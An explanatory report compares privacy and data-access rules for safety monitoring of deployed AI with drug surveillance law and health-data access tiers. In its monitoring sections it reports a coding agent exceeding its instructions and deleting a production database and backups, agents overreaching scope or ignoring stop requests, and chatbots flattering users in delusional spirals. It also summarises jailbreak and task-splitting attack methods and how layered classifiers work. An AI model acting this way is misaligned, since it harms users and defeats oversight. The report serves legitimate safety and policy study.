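# User privacy and data access for safety monitoring of deployed AI: what drug surveillance and health research show

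## Why safety monitoring needs private conversations

Post-deployment monitoring means watching a released AI model for misuse, harm to users and misbehaviour by the model itself. Developers test a model before release, but tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of, and the public then uses the model in ways nobody tried. Most of the evidence of what goes wrong is in users' conversations with the model. When the model works as an agent, running commands and using software on a person's behalf, the record of the conversation also includes those actions.

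The same conversations contain symptoms, confessions, legal problems and company secrets. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 16% reported using AI for social companionship. A company that wants to find the harm has to read these conversations or have a machine read them. Companies, legislators and courts are now working out who may read them and under what controls. Medicine faced a similar question much earlier, because rare drug harms show up only in patients' records.

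### Five uses of conversation data

People use the word "monitoring" for at least five activities, which need quite different amounts of private material.

The least intrusive form of monitoring scores each request as it arrives. A safety classifier, an automated system that scores prompts, responses or whole sessions for signs of harm, checks the request and the answer and can block either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how providers layer these checks: fast filters on all traffic, slower classifiers that take more compute on whatever the filters flag, and periodic passes over stored logs. The fast filters don't need stored conversations, so they work even under zero data retention (ZDR), where the provider stores no prompts or responses once it has processed a request.

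Linking activity across sessions and accounts requires stored records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. Each variation looks like an isolated failed request, so the company can recognise the series only if it still has the earlier attempts and can tell that they belong together. Detecting stolen credentials also requires stored records, because a thief using a bank's account looks like the bank until someone compares the new traffic with the old.

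A person then reads some of what automated review flags. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, human review still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. The reader needs the flagged text and enough context to tell a crime novelist from a stalker, but not the user's name, at least until the company decides to act against an account. Many customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that the reader had to be one of their own staff, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports.

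Measuring how common a harm is has a different aim, and researchers doing it are not interested in any particular user. Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people come for emotional support, advice or companionship, is a similar measurement, though of a use rather than a harm. A machine can read the conversations. But researchers need some way to tell whether a hundred flags came from a hundred people or from one, and to count harm rather than talk about harm, they also need to know what happened in those people's lives.

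Outside researchers can check the company's count and investigate questions the company has no reason to ask. At present, they often have to ask people for their chat logs. Moore and colleagues ran a survey from September 2025 to January 2026, recruiting partly through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and obtained 19 usable sets of logs. They want companies to share anonymised records of adverse events through secure repositories, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

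| Use | Text | Identity | History | Outcome in the user's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each request | The request and the answer | None | None beyond the open conversation | None |
| Linking sessions and accounts | Yes, or features that a machine extracts from it | A stable code for whoever is behind the accounts | Weeks or more | None |
| Human review of flags | The flagged passage and its surroundings | Only for action against an account | Often | Useful, seldom available |
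| Counting a harm | A sample, which a machine can read | Enough to count people and not messages | For harms that build up | Needed, unless talk of harm is all that counts |
| Research by outsiders | Often the full text | A code that links one person's records | Usually | Needed for any claim about effects |

### Why one exchange is often not enough

A classifier can detect plenty of misuse from a single message, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. The case for storing and linking conversations rests on misuse in which each exchange looks ordinary.

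Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. About three in four profiles were AI personas, although the studio advertised its service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of any role-play or companion app, and flirting is not misuse. The fraud lay in the operation as a whole, with its thousands of personas and a message allowance that users topped up by buying coins. Anthropic writes that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", which is slightly too strong, because in a few sampled cases the model mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in persona.

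Distress can build in the same unremarkable way. The 19 users whom Moore and colleagues studied had all shown signs of delusional thinking, often with the chatbot's encouragement. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and some of them exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. No reviewer would escalate a single flattering message like these. Only 69 messages, about one in 5,700, were confirmed to express suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. The study had no comparison group, and nobody knows how many contented users have logs full of the same flattery. A monitor in real use would have to tell the two groups apart.

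There is some evidence that information from earlier conversations helps a model respond safely. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and that the model can use in later conversations. In internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI had also trained the model to use such context better, so the improvement was not due to the notes alone, and the test conversations were simulations of high-risk situations. Real transcripts can also be used to build tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned the logs of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals into 677 test histories, and found that current chatbots still show the behaviors that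 mark such spirals.

Monitoring an AI agent requires comparing its actions with its instructions. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it without being asked. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental monitor of AI incidents, reports that the agent also deleted the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

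Deletion is routine in software work, and this one was a violation only because of an earlier instruction and because the task concerned a different environment. A classifier that saw only the command would have had neither fact. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the request is harmless and can be completed within bounds, but the agent does more than the user authorized. Milder cases occur regularly. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, overreach accounts for 10.2% of the failures, such as when an agent treats a question about code as permission to change it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) classifies 27 of its 199 agent incidents as cases where agents left their scope.

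The better argument for letting the provider read conversations is that it could catch overreach that users don't notice and might stop an agent midway. A deleted database is a poor argument for it, since the owner notices at once. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) cites an agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop as one reason to check related interactions together.

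### Names, codes and false alarms

An obvious response is to take the names out. De-identification means removing or altering details so that a record no longer points to a person. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, had identifiers removed from its members' logs before Moore's team read them. Pseudonymisation replaces names with codes, so that one person's records stay linked and whoever holds the key can trace them back to that person. Linking sessions requires at least these codes, because without them the hundreds of jailbreak attempts in Anthropic's example would seem to come from hundreds of different people.

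Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes. In a conversation, the risk comes more from the details people give about their lives than from their names. A town, a job, a divorce and a child's illness may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information despite pseudonymisation or aggregation, and they list balancing comprehensive user data against privacy as one of the field's open problems.

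A monitoring system's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are real cases. Moore's team had a language model label every message, and two researchers then read everything it had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, a positive predictive value of 85%, and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, or 62%. The model's sensitivity is unknown because someone would have to search the rest of the 391,562 messages for missed cases to measure it.

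Improving one of these measures tends to worsen the other. The researchers had set a high threshold for these labels to reduce false alarms, which meant missing more real cases. A lower threshold catches more of them but also sends more innocent messages to human reviewers, who then read private conversations unnecessarily. Automated detection leaves gaps in any case. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Good instruments exist for detecting service incidents like these, and a user's slow decline is presumably harder to detect.

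### What monitoring costs users

The most obvious harm to privacy is that strangers read what users said in confidence. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI uses both automated systems and human reviewers. Anthropic allows only a small set of approved people to review the conversations it retains from its most capable models, and it records every access in a log they cannot alter. Even with such controls, people still read users' conversations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that oversight of training runs never did.

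Monitoring can also reach people who don't know they are using the company's model. In its misuse report, Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of forwarding its customers' requests to Claude without telling them. During the investigation, Anthropic learned, and then published, that an engineer who believed they were using Moonshot's model had typed in internal code and live passwords from several major companies.

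Anything in storage can leak. The same report describes extortionists who broke into one software provider and took the data of roughly 200 of its customer organisations. A judge can also order a company to preserve or hand over data it holds, but not data it never kept. And a company may be tempted to use data stored for one purpose for another, such as training new models. Anthropic evidently expected people to suspect this, since it insisted when announcing customer-held storage that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Resellers of access to US models have already saved their users' exchanges without telling them and sold the transcripts to laboratories that wanted training data.

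Self-censorship is the hardest harm to measure, because logs don't contain the questions people decided not to type. People who expect someone to read their conversations may leave out the worst details or not ask at all. This hurts them and also weakens the monitoring, since the missing conversations are likely to be the important ones.

### The medical parallel and where it breaks

Before a drug goes on sale, its maker often tests it on only a few thousand people. A harm that strikes one patient in 10,000 will probably not occur in a trial of 3,000, and if it occurs once, nobody can tell whether the drug caused it. Trials also run for a limited time and tend to leave out people who are old, pregnant or ill with something else. So regulators keep monitoring the drug after approval, when a larger and more varied group of people takes it.

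Once a drug is in use, the evidence of its harms lies in confidential records, such as what patients told a doctor and what the hospital wrote down when they fell ill. Regulators collect spontaneous reports, which clinicians, patients and manufacturers can submit when they suspect a harm, though many never do. Regulators also carry out active surveillance, a systematic search of existing records. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses the US vaccine-reporting system VAERS as a model for monitoring AI. A single report of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccination doesn't prove that the vaccine caused it. When such reports become more frequent than usual, officials have a signal, a pattern that suggests a harm and calls for investigation.

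AI models change more often than drugs, which stay the same molecule for decades. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and the company reversed the change about a week later. Dai and colleagues use the episode to show that users can report problems that testing missed. It also shows that there may be little time to collect reports on any one version. Anthropic currently offers Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and a harm rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

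Some AI users also try to evade safety monitoring, which patients rarely do in drug surveillance. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers, who the company believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, targeted roughly thirty organisations by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Others spread their activity across many accounts. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it says used thousands of fraudulent accounts. To detect such users, a company wants payment details and network addresses, which a drug-safety study can do without, and it has reason to keep its detection methods secret.

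The third difference, which may matter most for research, is that a conversation rarely includes what happened next, while a medical record usually does. Moore's team could confirm some of the events in their logs only because journalists had investigated them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Railway, the hosting company, said it later restored PocketOS's data, a recovery the agent's session could not have recorded. To learn whether a flagged user came to harm, a company has to ask that user or link the chat to some other record, and linking requires knowing more about who the user is.

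## How health law lets safety data flow without consent

To connect a harm with its cause, someone has to examine patients' records, and in medicine this often happens without the patients' consent. Consent can be hard to get because a patient killed by a drug cannot give it, and a researcher studying thousands of old records could not trace most of the people in them. Health law in the US and Europe therefore restricts access to records by default but allows it for listed purposes. Lawmakers attached conditions to each purpose, and those conditions set how much privacy is given up for how much safety.

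### A liver failure in a US hospital

The main US health-privacy rule, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), binds "covered entities", mostly hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and health insurers. They generally need a patient's written authorization to use or share information that identifies the patient, except for treatment, billing and running the organisation. eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* (section 164.512 of the federal regulations) lists twelve groups of further exceptions, including public health, research, court orders, organ donation and national security.

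Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a failing liver six weeks after starting a new arthritis drug. She has no viral hepatitis and doesn't drink, so her doctor suspects the drug. The hospital may report her case to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US medicines. *Public Health*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists the FDA among the public health authorities that can receive such reports without the patient's authorization.

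The hospital may also write directly to the manufacturer. Paragraph (b) of the rule allows disclosure to a company under FDA jurisdiction that is responsible for the product, if the purpose concerns the product's quality, safety or effectiveness. Adverse-event reports, recalls and post-marketing surveillance all qualify. HHS tells hospitals they can find the responsible company on the product label. Paragraph (b) would not let the hospital send the woman's file to a competitor, or to the manufacturer for use in marketing.

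The Privacy Rule permits both disclosures but does not require them, and no general federal rule requires US doctors to report suspected drug reactions.

The hospital must also limit what it sends to the "minimum necessary", a test set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. It writes a standard protocol for routine disclosures and reviews unusual requests individually. It may send an entire medical record only if there is a specific reason why the purpose needs all of it. The manufacturer would get the liver tests, the doses, the dates and the woman's other medicines, but probably not the notes on a miscarriage ten years ago. If an FDA official states that a request covers only what the agency needs, the hospital may reasonably rely on that. It may also rely on requests from other covered entities and from researchers with the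 right paperwork, but it has to judge a manufacturer's request itself.

Once the letter reaches the company, reporting becomes mandatory. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a manufacturer to send the FDA an "Alert report" on every serious and unexpected adverse experience within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. "Serious" covers death, immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects, plus events that could lead to one of these without medical treatment. "Unexpected" means that the drug's current label doesn't list the event. In the regulation's example, if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, then hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue, is still unexpected because it is more severe. The deadline applies even if the drug's pharmacology made liver damage predictable.

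The duty to report covers any adverse event associated with the drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", which stops a company from delaying a report while it argues about causation. For events in a formal post-marketing study, however, the 15-day duty applies only if the company concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible. After an Alert report, the company must investigate and send any new information within another 15 days. It reports less urgent events to the FDA every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. The FDA may withdraw the drug's approval if the company fails to keep records or file reports.

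### Protection for those who report

A company that must report events it may not have caused will worry about how those reports look in court. The regulation therefore lets the company deny that a report is an admission that the drug caused or contributed to the harm. The disclaimer is "not a blanket defense" against other liability (Minsk, 2013, *Adverse Event Reporting for Pharmaceutical Products*), so the woman can still sue and try to prove that the drug destroyed her liver.

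Pseudonymisation protects the patient, which means the company should replace her name and address in the report with a code. The FDA still receives her age, sex, weight, test results and relevant medical history. It also receives the name of the person who reported the event, even when that person is the patient. But it does not release the names of patients, health professionals or hospitals to the public, or geographical details that would identify them.

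The hospital may also want to know whether it made a mistake, perhaps by missing an early blood test. Staff are unlikely to be frank if a plaintiff's lawyer can later obtain what they wrote, so the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 creates a privilege. A hospital can voluntarily send its analysis to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that the health department lists for the purpose. Material prepared for that body is confidential, and nobody can subpoena it or use it in court, with narrow exceptions such as evidence of a crime. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith.

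The privilege doesn't cover the woman's medical record or any other original record, so she keeps the evidence she would need for a lawsuit. It also doesn't cover reports that another law requires the hospital to make. Both the privilege and the no-admission rule are legal safe harbors, which protect against liability for sharing or investigating under set conditions. The no-admission rule applies to a compulsory report, while the privilege encourages a voluntary one.

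### A researcher asks for similar records

A year later, a liver specialist reads about the case and wants to compare it with others at a dozen hospitals. She can start before any board has approved a study. HIPAA allows a "review preparatory to research", in which she looks through identifiable records to see, for example, whether there are enough cases. She has to assure the hospital that she needs the records for this purpose and won't take any of the information out of the hospital.

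For the study itself, she could ask for de-identified data, which HIPAA no longer restricts. The Safe Harbor method requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier of the patient and her relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, email and internet addresses, record and account numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The list also includes places smaller than a state, but the hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. It can keep only the year of a date, and must change ages over 89 to "90 or older". The last item on the list is any other unique number, characteristic or code. The data don't qualify if the hospital actually knows that someone could still use them to identify the patient.

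Reducing dates to the year removes information that a study of liver injury needs. Doctors judge whether a drug was responsible partly by how soon the injury followed the first dose. If the record gives only "2025" for both the first dose and the jaundice, the gap could be two weeks or eleven months. Free text is also much harder to de-identify than a birth-date field, because it requires finding every relative, employer and town mentioned in a doctor's notes. Chatbot conversations are almost entirely free text.

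Expert determination, HIPAA's other route to de-identification, relies on a judgement instead of a checklist. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must determine, and document the analysis showing, that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The data can keep exact dates if the rest reveals little enough. According to JD Supra's summary of HHS guidance, no specific degree or certificate makes someone an expert, and both routes leave some risk even when applied properly. Researchers have since tested that risk by trying to identify people in de-identified data.

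Under both methods, the hospital may give each record a code that lets it find the patient again. The code can't be based on information about the patient, and the hospital can't reveal how to reverse it. If the researcher discovers something urgent, the hospital can use the code to identify the patient.

A limited data set would probably suit the liver study best. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep full dates, towns and whole ZIP codes. The list of 16 has no catch-all for other unique codes, so a study code can link one patient's records. HIPAA still protects these data because they could identify someone, and the researcher may use them only for research, public health or health care operations.

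She must also sign a data use agreement that sets out what she may do with the data and who may see them. She agrees to safeguard the data, to report any use outside the agreement, to hold anyone working for her to the same terms, and not to identify or contact the patients. If the hospital learns of a pattern of serious breaches and can't stop it, it must stop sharing the data with her and report the problem to the health department. The Privacy Rule doesn't require a board to approve any of this.

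Sometimes she will need names, for instance to look up in death records what happened to the patients. An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that reviews research on people, can then waive the need for authorization. So can a privacy board, which must include at least one member with no ties to the hospital or the researchers. Before granting a waiver, the board has to find that:

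- the study poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, taking into account an adequate plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible unless there is a reason to keep them, and written assurances against passing the information on or reusing it, with limited exceptions;
- the researcher could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
- the researcher could not practicably do the study without this information.

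A lot depends on the meaning of "practicably". Asking twenty patients at one clinic for consent is practicable, while tracing thousands of former patients at a dozen hospitals usually isn't. Boards could reasonably disagree about the cases in between. The test concerns the feasibility of the research, so the board doesn't have to show that the patients would have agreed.

The woman with the failing liver cannot veto any of these uses, but the Privacy Rule entitles her to a list of disclosures of her record from the previous six years. The list must include disclosures to the FDA, to the manufacturer and under a research waiver. It can leave out limited data sets, so she may never learn that her record was in one.

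### European law

HIPAA binds particular kinds of organisation, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, whether a hospital or a software company. Article 9 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), prohibits processing health data but lists exceptions, of which explicit consent is only one.

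Article 9(2)(i) lifts the prohibition where processing is necessary for public health, including the quality and safety of medicines and medical devices. The exception needs a basis in EU or national law that provides specific safeguards, in particular professional secrecy. Ireland provides that basis in section 53 of its *Data Protection Act 2018*, which largely repeats the European wording. Under Recital 54, an explanatory passage reproduced in Prighter's *Processing of Special Category Data in Public Health Sector*, such processing may take place without the patient's consent. The recital also states that it should not lead to employers, insurers or banks processing the data for other purposes.

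Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR also allows health data to be used without consent for scientific research and statistics, on the basis of a law with safeguards. Research must also comply with Article 89, which requires measures to keep personal data to a minimum, such as pseudonymisation. Researchers must use data that no longer identify anybody if such data would serve the purpose. National law may limit some of people's rights, such as the right to see their data or to object to their use, where exercising them would seriously impair the research. Imperial College London's *Public health research* treats public health research as a subset of scientific research under the GDPR, with some provisions of its own.

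This leaves a lot to national law, and hospitals can't always tell what it permits. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, complains that countries, regions and even departments of one organisation interpret the research provisions differently, and that cautious institutions sometimes hesitate to share data. The complaint is plausible, because a hospital that is allowed but not required to share data will usually find it safer to refuse, though the group wants sharing to be easier and so has reason to stress the obstacles.

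The EU's medicines code, Directive 2001/83/EC, requires drug companies to report every serious suspected side effect to EudraVigilance, the EU's central database, within 15 days, and non-serious ones that occur in the EU within 90 days. National authorities must forward reports from doctors and patients by the same deadlines. The EU's 15-day rule is broader than the American one because it also covers serious reactions already listed on the drug's label.

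The European Health Data Space Regulation will make sharing compulsory for research as well, as part of its rules on "secondary use", meaning use for something other than the patient's own care. Most of the regulation applies from 26 March 2027, but most of the rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029. Hospitals and other holders will then have to supply data when a national health data access body has issued a permit. They will normally have three months, and the access body can fine them for each day of delay. The data include health records, insurance claims, disease registries and data from wellness apps, a category that might include some mental-health chatbots but is unlikely to include general-purpose assistants. The rules will also cover genetic data, clinical-trial data and some other categories from 2031.

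To get a permit, the liver specialist would have to explain her purpose, name everyone who will see the data and show that she is qualified to use them. The access body checks the purpose against a closed list and normally decides within three months. It provides anonymised data unless she shows that they aren't enough. In that case, it provides pseudonymised data, and only the access body or a trusted third party can trace the codes back to patients. The permit can last up to ten years, with one extension. An applicant who needs only a statistic can request it without seeing any patient records.

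She would analyse the records in a secure research environment, a controlled computer system from which researchers cannot take records away. Only people named in the permit can get in, the system logs what they do, and the access body checks that downloads contain no personal data. England's OpenSAFELY and the FDA's Sentinel also let researchers or regulators learn from records without giving them copies.

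The regulation prohibits some uses of the data, including advertising, making decisions that harm the people the data describes, and offering worse terms for jobs, insurance or credit. Anyone who uses the data for a banned purpose, takes personal data out of the secure environment or tries to re-identify a patient faces a fine of up to €20 million. For a company, the limit is 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. HIPAA has no comparable ban on outsiders re-identifying patients from de-identified data they receive.

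The specialist would also have to inform the access body if she came across a significant finding about a patient's health, and the access body would inform the hospital. The hospital would then have to tell the patient or the patient's doctor, under conditions that national law sets, unless the patient had asked not to know.

Unlike the woman in the US hospital, a European patient can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, though this doesn't stop projects that already have a permit. But a country may pass a law that overrides opt-outs for public health bodies, or others acting for public authorities, if they need the data for official public health work or important research and can't get them another way in time. Drug surveillance could fall under that exception, so in some countries the data may still include people who opted out.

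Doctors in England owe patients a common-law duty of confidentiality, in addition to their duties under the UK's version of the GDPR. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows the health secretary to make regulations that set the duty of confidentiality aside for medical purposes, including research. Applicants have to show that asking for consent isn't practicable and that anonymised data would not be enough. An independent panel, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, advises on each application. The Health Research Authority then decides on research applications, and the health secretary decides on the others. Approval lifts only the duty of confidentiality, so data protection law still applies. Projects must also report back every year, and the data usually exclude people who have registered a national opt-out.

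### What the rules have in common

| Rule | Purpose | Recipient | Main conditions | Can the patient refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, product safety | Quality, safety or effectiveness of an FDA-regulated product | The company responsible for it | Minimum necessary | No |
| HIPAA, limited data set | Research, public health or health care operations | Those named in the agreement | No direct identifiers; no attempt to identify or contact patients | No |
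| HIPAA, research waiver | The study that the board reviewed | Its researchers | Minimal privacy risk; early destruction of identifiers | No |
| European Health Data Space permit | A purpose on a closed list | People named in the permit | Secure environment; no personal data leave | Yes, unless national law overrides it |
| Section 251 approval | The medical purpose approved | The approved applicant | Consent impracticable; yearly review | Usually |

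In each of these cases, the law allows data to go without consent to a stated recipient for a stated purpose, and attaches safeguards. Other duties still apply, including security and limits on the amount of data and on passing them on. By contrast, HIPAA lets de-identified data go to anyone for any purpose. That makes sense only if the data can't be traced back to a patient, so the protection depends entirely on how well they were de-identified.

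This structure would be hard to copy for AI because an AI company both makes the product and holds the conversations. In the liver case, the hospital holds the record, another company made the drug, and the Privacy Rule governs what the hospital passes to that company. A rule about who may receive a record wouldn't control what an AI company does with the records it already has, or require it to look for harm in them.

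### Whether exemptions widen

Privacy advocates object that exemptions tend to grow. People confide in a doctor under one set of rules, and lawmakers later allow their existing records to be used for new purposes. HIPAA offers some support for this objection. Under the version that HHS issued in December 2000, a hospital could report an adverse event to a company only if the FDA required or directed that company to pass such reports on. An August 2002 amendment replaced this with the present wording, which covers any activity related to a product's quality, safety or effectiveness and lists adverse-event reports as one example.

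In 2016, HHS added a new purpose by allowing certain state bodies to report people who are barred from owning a firearm on mental-health grounds to the national background-check system for gun buyers. Section 164.512 also allows hospitals to give the police limited information, such as a name, an address and a blood type, to help them find a suspect. A record kept for someone's care, or for safety research, can therefore be used for purposes unrelated to health.

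The EU is debating a wider exemption. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, by the law firm William Fry, the package would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time and automatically treat research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. The GDPR already treats further use for research as compatible if it meets the safeguards in Article 89, so the definition could matter more. A loose one might let a company claim the research provisions for ordinary product development. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that more than 130 civil society organisations and unions have called the whole package the largest rollback of digital rights the EU has attempted.

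Exemptions can also stay the same or shrink. The product-safety clause in govinfo's *45 CFR Subtitle A (10–1–04 Edition) § 164.512* (2004) lists product tracking, recalls and post-marketing surveillance in the same words as today's clause. The provision for gun background checks allows disclosure of only identifying details and bars any diagnostic or clinical information. In England, the government loosened the rules in 2020 by issuing notices that required health bodies to share confidential records to deal with COVID-19, but the notices expired in 2022.

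Objections have changed the Digital Omnibus too. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the member states that dropped both the wider definition of research and a change to the definition of personal data. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

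The definition of research is still under discussion, however. A compromise text from the Council of the EU proposes one based on principles such as a systematic method, ethical standards and verifiable results, and would treat research as a compatible purpose without a further test. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, which argues on behalf of research organisations, also calls for a definition based on method rather than on the research's expected contribution to innovation. That would make it harder for a company to relabel product development as research, although a company that follows a scientific method could still qualify. The member states have yet to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

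Attempts to narrow an exemption don't always last. In 2024 HHS prohibited disclosures for investigations into people who had sought or provided lawful reproductive care, but a federal judge in Texas struck down the prohibition in June 2025.

The objection applies more to the list of purposes than to the product-safety clause, which has hardly changed since 2002. Most of the growth has come from new purposes added alongside that clause, and the EU may add to it by using a broad word like "research". The European Health Data Space has a closed list of purposes and bans decisions that harm the people in the data, which leaves less room for such growth than a list of examples would. Lawmakers can still amend a closed list, though, and a new purpose would apply to every record still held.

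## How researchers and regulators reach health records

Even when the law lets a hospital or insurer share records for drug safety, someone has to decide how much of each record the recipient sees. Health agencies and research bodies do this with access tiers, which define who may see what, for which purpose and under which controls. Anyone can look up reports of suspected side effects online, but far fewer people may read a patient's hospital notes, and they usually do so to check whether the patient had the illness that insurance records suggest.

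### Public reports

The report on the American woman's failing liver would go into a public database. For years this was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026, the agency launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. AEMS also replaces the agency's databases for vaccines, medical devices, food and other products. The FDA says the seven old databases handled about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter.

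Public reports can show that people suspect a drug of causing liver failure, but not how often the drug causes it. The FDA warns that AEMS contains duplicate and incomplete reports, that nobody has medically confirmed them, and that users can't calculate a rate from the reports. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people took the drug and how many cases went unreported.

The EU's database, EudraVigilance, shows different people different amounts of the same report. The European Medicines Agency (2025), which runs it, divides each report into 272 fields, and its access policy sets out who may see each field.

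| Who | Fields visible, out of 272 | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| The public and health professionals | 53 | Nothing |
| The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre, and regulators outside the EU | 134 | A data-transfer arrangement for the centre, a specific request for the regulators |
| Universities and non-profit research bodies in the European Economic Area (EEA) | 228 | A research request and a signed confidentiality undertaking |
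| Drug companies | 228, plus the case narrative if they need it to assess a signal | Registration, and a signed undertaking for the narrative |
| Regulators in the EEA, the European Commission and the agency itself | 272 | Authorisation of the individual staff member |

Companies can also see every field of the reports they submitted themselves.

Most of the information withheld from the public concerns the patient. The public can see four of the 96 fields on patient characteristics, while academics can see 87. The public also can't see test results or the narrative. They can therefore learn that someone taking the arthritis drug developed liver failure, but not the liver-enzyme values or medical history that would help them judge whether the drug caused it.

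The agency has also removed some less obvious clues to people's identities. Many organisations put a country code in a report's case number, so the public version shows a meaningless number instead. It also shows "EEA Regulator" in place of the name of the national authority, since a rare reaction in a small country might identify one person. In April 2025 the agency withdrew two free-text fields from the version for academics because they occasionally contained personal data.

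### Data that researchers can download

To get the 228 fields, an academic team sends the European Medicines Agency a request of up to 1,500 words. It covers the research question, the methods, the likely effect on public health and the person who will look after the data. The team also describes how it will check its publications for details that could identify someone, and every member signs the undertaking, which forbids passing the data to anyone else. The agency doesn't judge the quality of the research. It prepares and sends an extract, then relies on the researchers to keep their promises.

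UK Biobank shows how such promises fail. It holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data. In March 2026 the Guardian found that researchers had exposed de-identified data online dozens of times. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that one of these datasets held millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants.

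A month later, someone offered data on 500,000 participants for sale on a Chinese website. UK Biobank, which had made the data available to three research institutions, responded by suspending all researchers' access, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). The local news report *UK Biobank Data Breach Affects Half a Million Participants* adds that approved researchers had improperly shared data they were allowed to download. Officials knew of no confirmed purchases.

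According to the same report, there had been at least 198 known exposures since the previous summer, most of which happened when researchers accidentally uploaded data to code-sharing sites along with their programs. Even if a different researcher caused each exposure, fewer than one in a hundred of those who have used the data were responsible. Training and contracts can make such mistakes rarer, but a resource with thousands of users will still have some, and nobody can take back a file once others have copied it.

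UK Biobank's chief executive said that the data that researchers had put online contained no personally identifying information. Rocher and Morley reply that people can often be re-identified from such data.

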